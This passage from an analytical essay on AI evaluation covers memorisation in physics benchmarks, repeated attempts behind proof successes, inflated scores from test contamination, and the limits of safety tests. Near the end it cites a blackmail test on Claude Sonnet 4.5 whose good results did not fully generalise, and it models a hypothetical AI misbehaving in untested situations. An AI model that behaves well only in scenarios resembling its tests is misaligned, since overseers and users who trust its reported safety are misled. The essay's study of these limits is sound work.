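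Recall still helped a great deal. Without access to the internet, GPT-6 Astra got 46 of the 50 right, and most other agents' scores also changed little. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques and doesn't need great originality. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that some answers had leaked. Even so, much of physicists' work consists of adapting memorised methods to new cases, and doing this is a real ability by the standard the LessWrong readers proposed.

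### Why hard problems don't show reliability on easy ones

A model that proves a famous conjecture may still make mistakes that a child would notice. One reason is that mathematicians can try many times and keep only what works. If a system has a probability $p$ of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has about a 99% chance of proving it at least once in 500 attempts, and the proof checker Lean can reject all the failures. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to walk to the car wash gets only one answer and has no such checker to reject it if it is wrong.

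*Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) complains that OpenAI didn't disclose how often its system had failed or how the company had trained it. Marcus says the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only in mathematics. He is right that we can't infer the failure rate from 372 successes. The physics results make the narrower explanation less likely, at least for OpenAI's models in general, because those results are in another subject and Lean did not check them. But the physics problems, like the mathematical ones, were precisely stated and had definite answers.

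Everyday questions like the car-wash question are often harder in a different way, because they leave something important unsaid. The best models of late 2026 also made mistakes on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

Models' mathematical ability is uneven. Moshkovitz found that the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture often cited irrelevant work and was so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would let them produce far more results than they had. Many more results did appear two months later, but they don't show that models had become better at everything. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, still finds that models need considerable supervision. When an argument looks promising,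 he asks two or three other models to look for faults, then reads it critically himself.

The size of the physics test also limits what it can show about reliability. With 49 successes in 50, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 89% to almost 100%, so the model could still fail one similar problem in ten.

### What goes wrong when people trust a patched answer

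A benchmark is useful because its questions stand in for many others that nobody has time to ask. Training on near-copies of the questions breaks that connection. If a model has learned the answers to a share $c$ of the test and gets a share $a$ of other questions right, its score will be

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorized the answers to half of a test. It will score 80% on that test, so a customer who chooses by score will buy it over a better model that can answer 70% of new questions but has never seen the test.

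This can happen without dishonesty, since copies of a public test easily end up in training data. Chandra and colleagues have published all 50 of their physics problems so others can use them. A high score from a model trained later will therefore be weaker evidence than GPT-6 Astra's was, unless testers write new variants.

Safety tests have the same weakness, and the consequences can be worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on the blackmail test, for example, didn't fully carry over to very different situations. In an invented case, a model misbehaves in none of 300 test scenarios. Its true rate of misconduct in situations like these is then probably below 1%. But if only a fifth of the difficult situations it meets at work resemble the test, and it misbehaves in 3% of the others, the overall rate could be

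$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 3\% = 2.4\%$$

A company that reports only the perfect score is telling the truth, but readers will easily misunderstand it. The company should also say whether it trained the model on similar scenarios, and how the model behaved in scenarios it kept out of training.

Users have to judge a system from a handful of answers, and they naturally judge it as they would a person. A person who can do advanced physics can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but a language model that can do advanced physics may not be able to. A patch makes the system harder to judge by removing a useful warning. While "strawberry" was a famous failure, many people knew not to rely on ChatGPT for counting letters. If OpenAI had fixed only that word, a user who tried it would have gotten the right answer and might then have trusted the chatbot to check the length of a hundred product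 codes.

One silly answer can lead people to dismiss a system that could do their work well. They can learn more by testing it on a few of their own unpublished tasks with answers they already know, including some easy ones.
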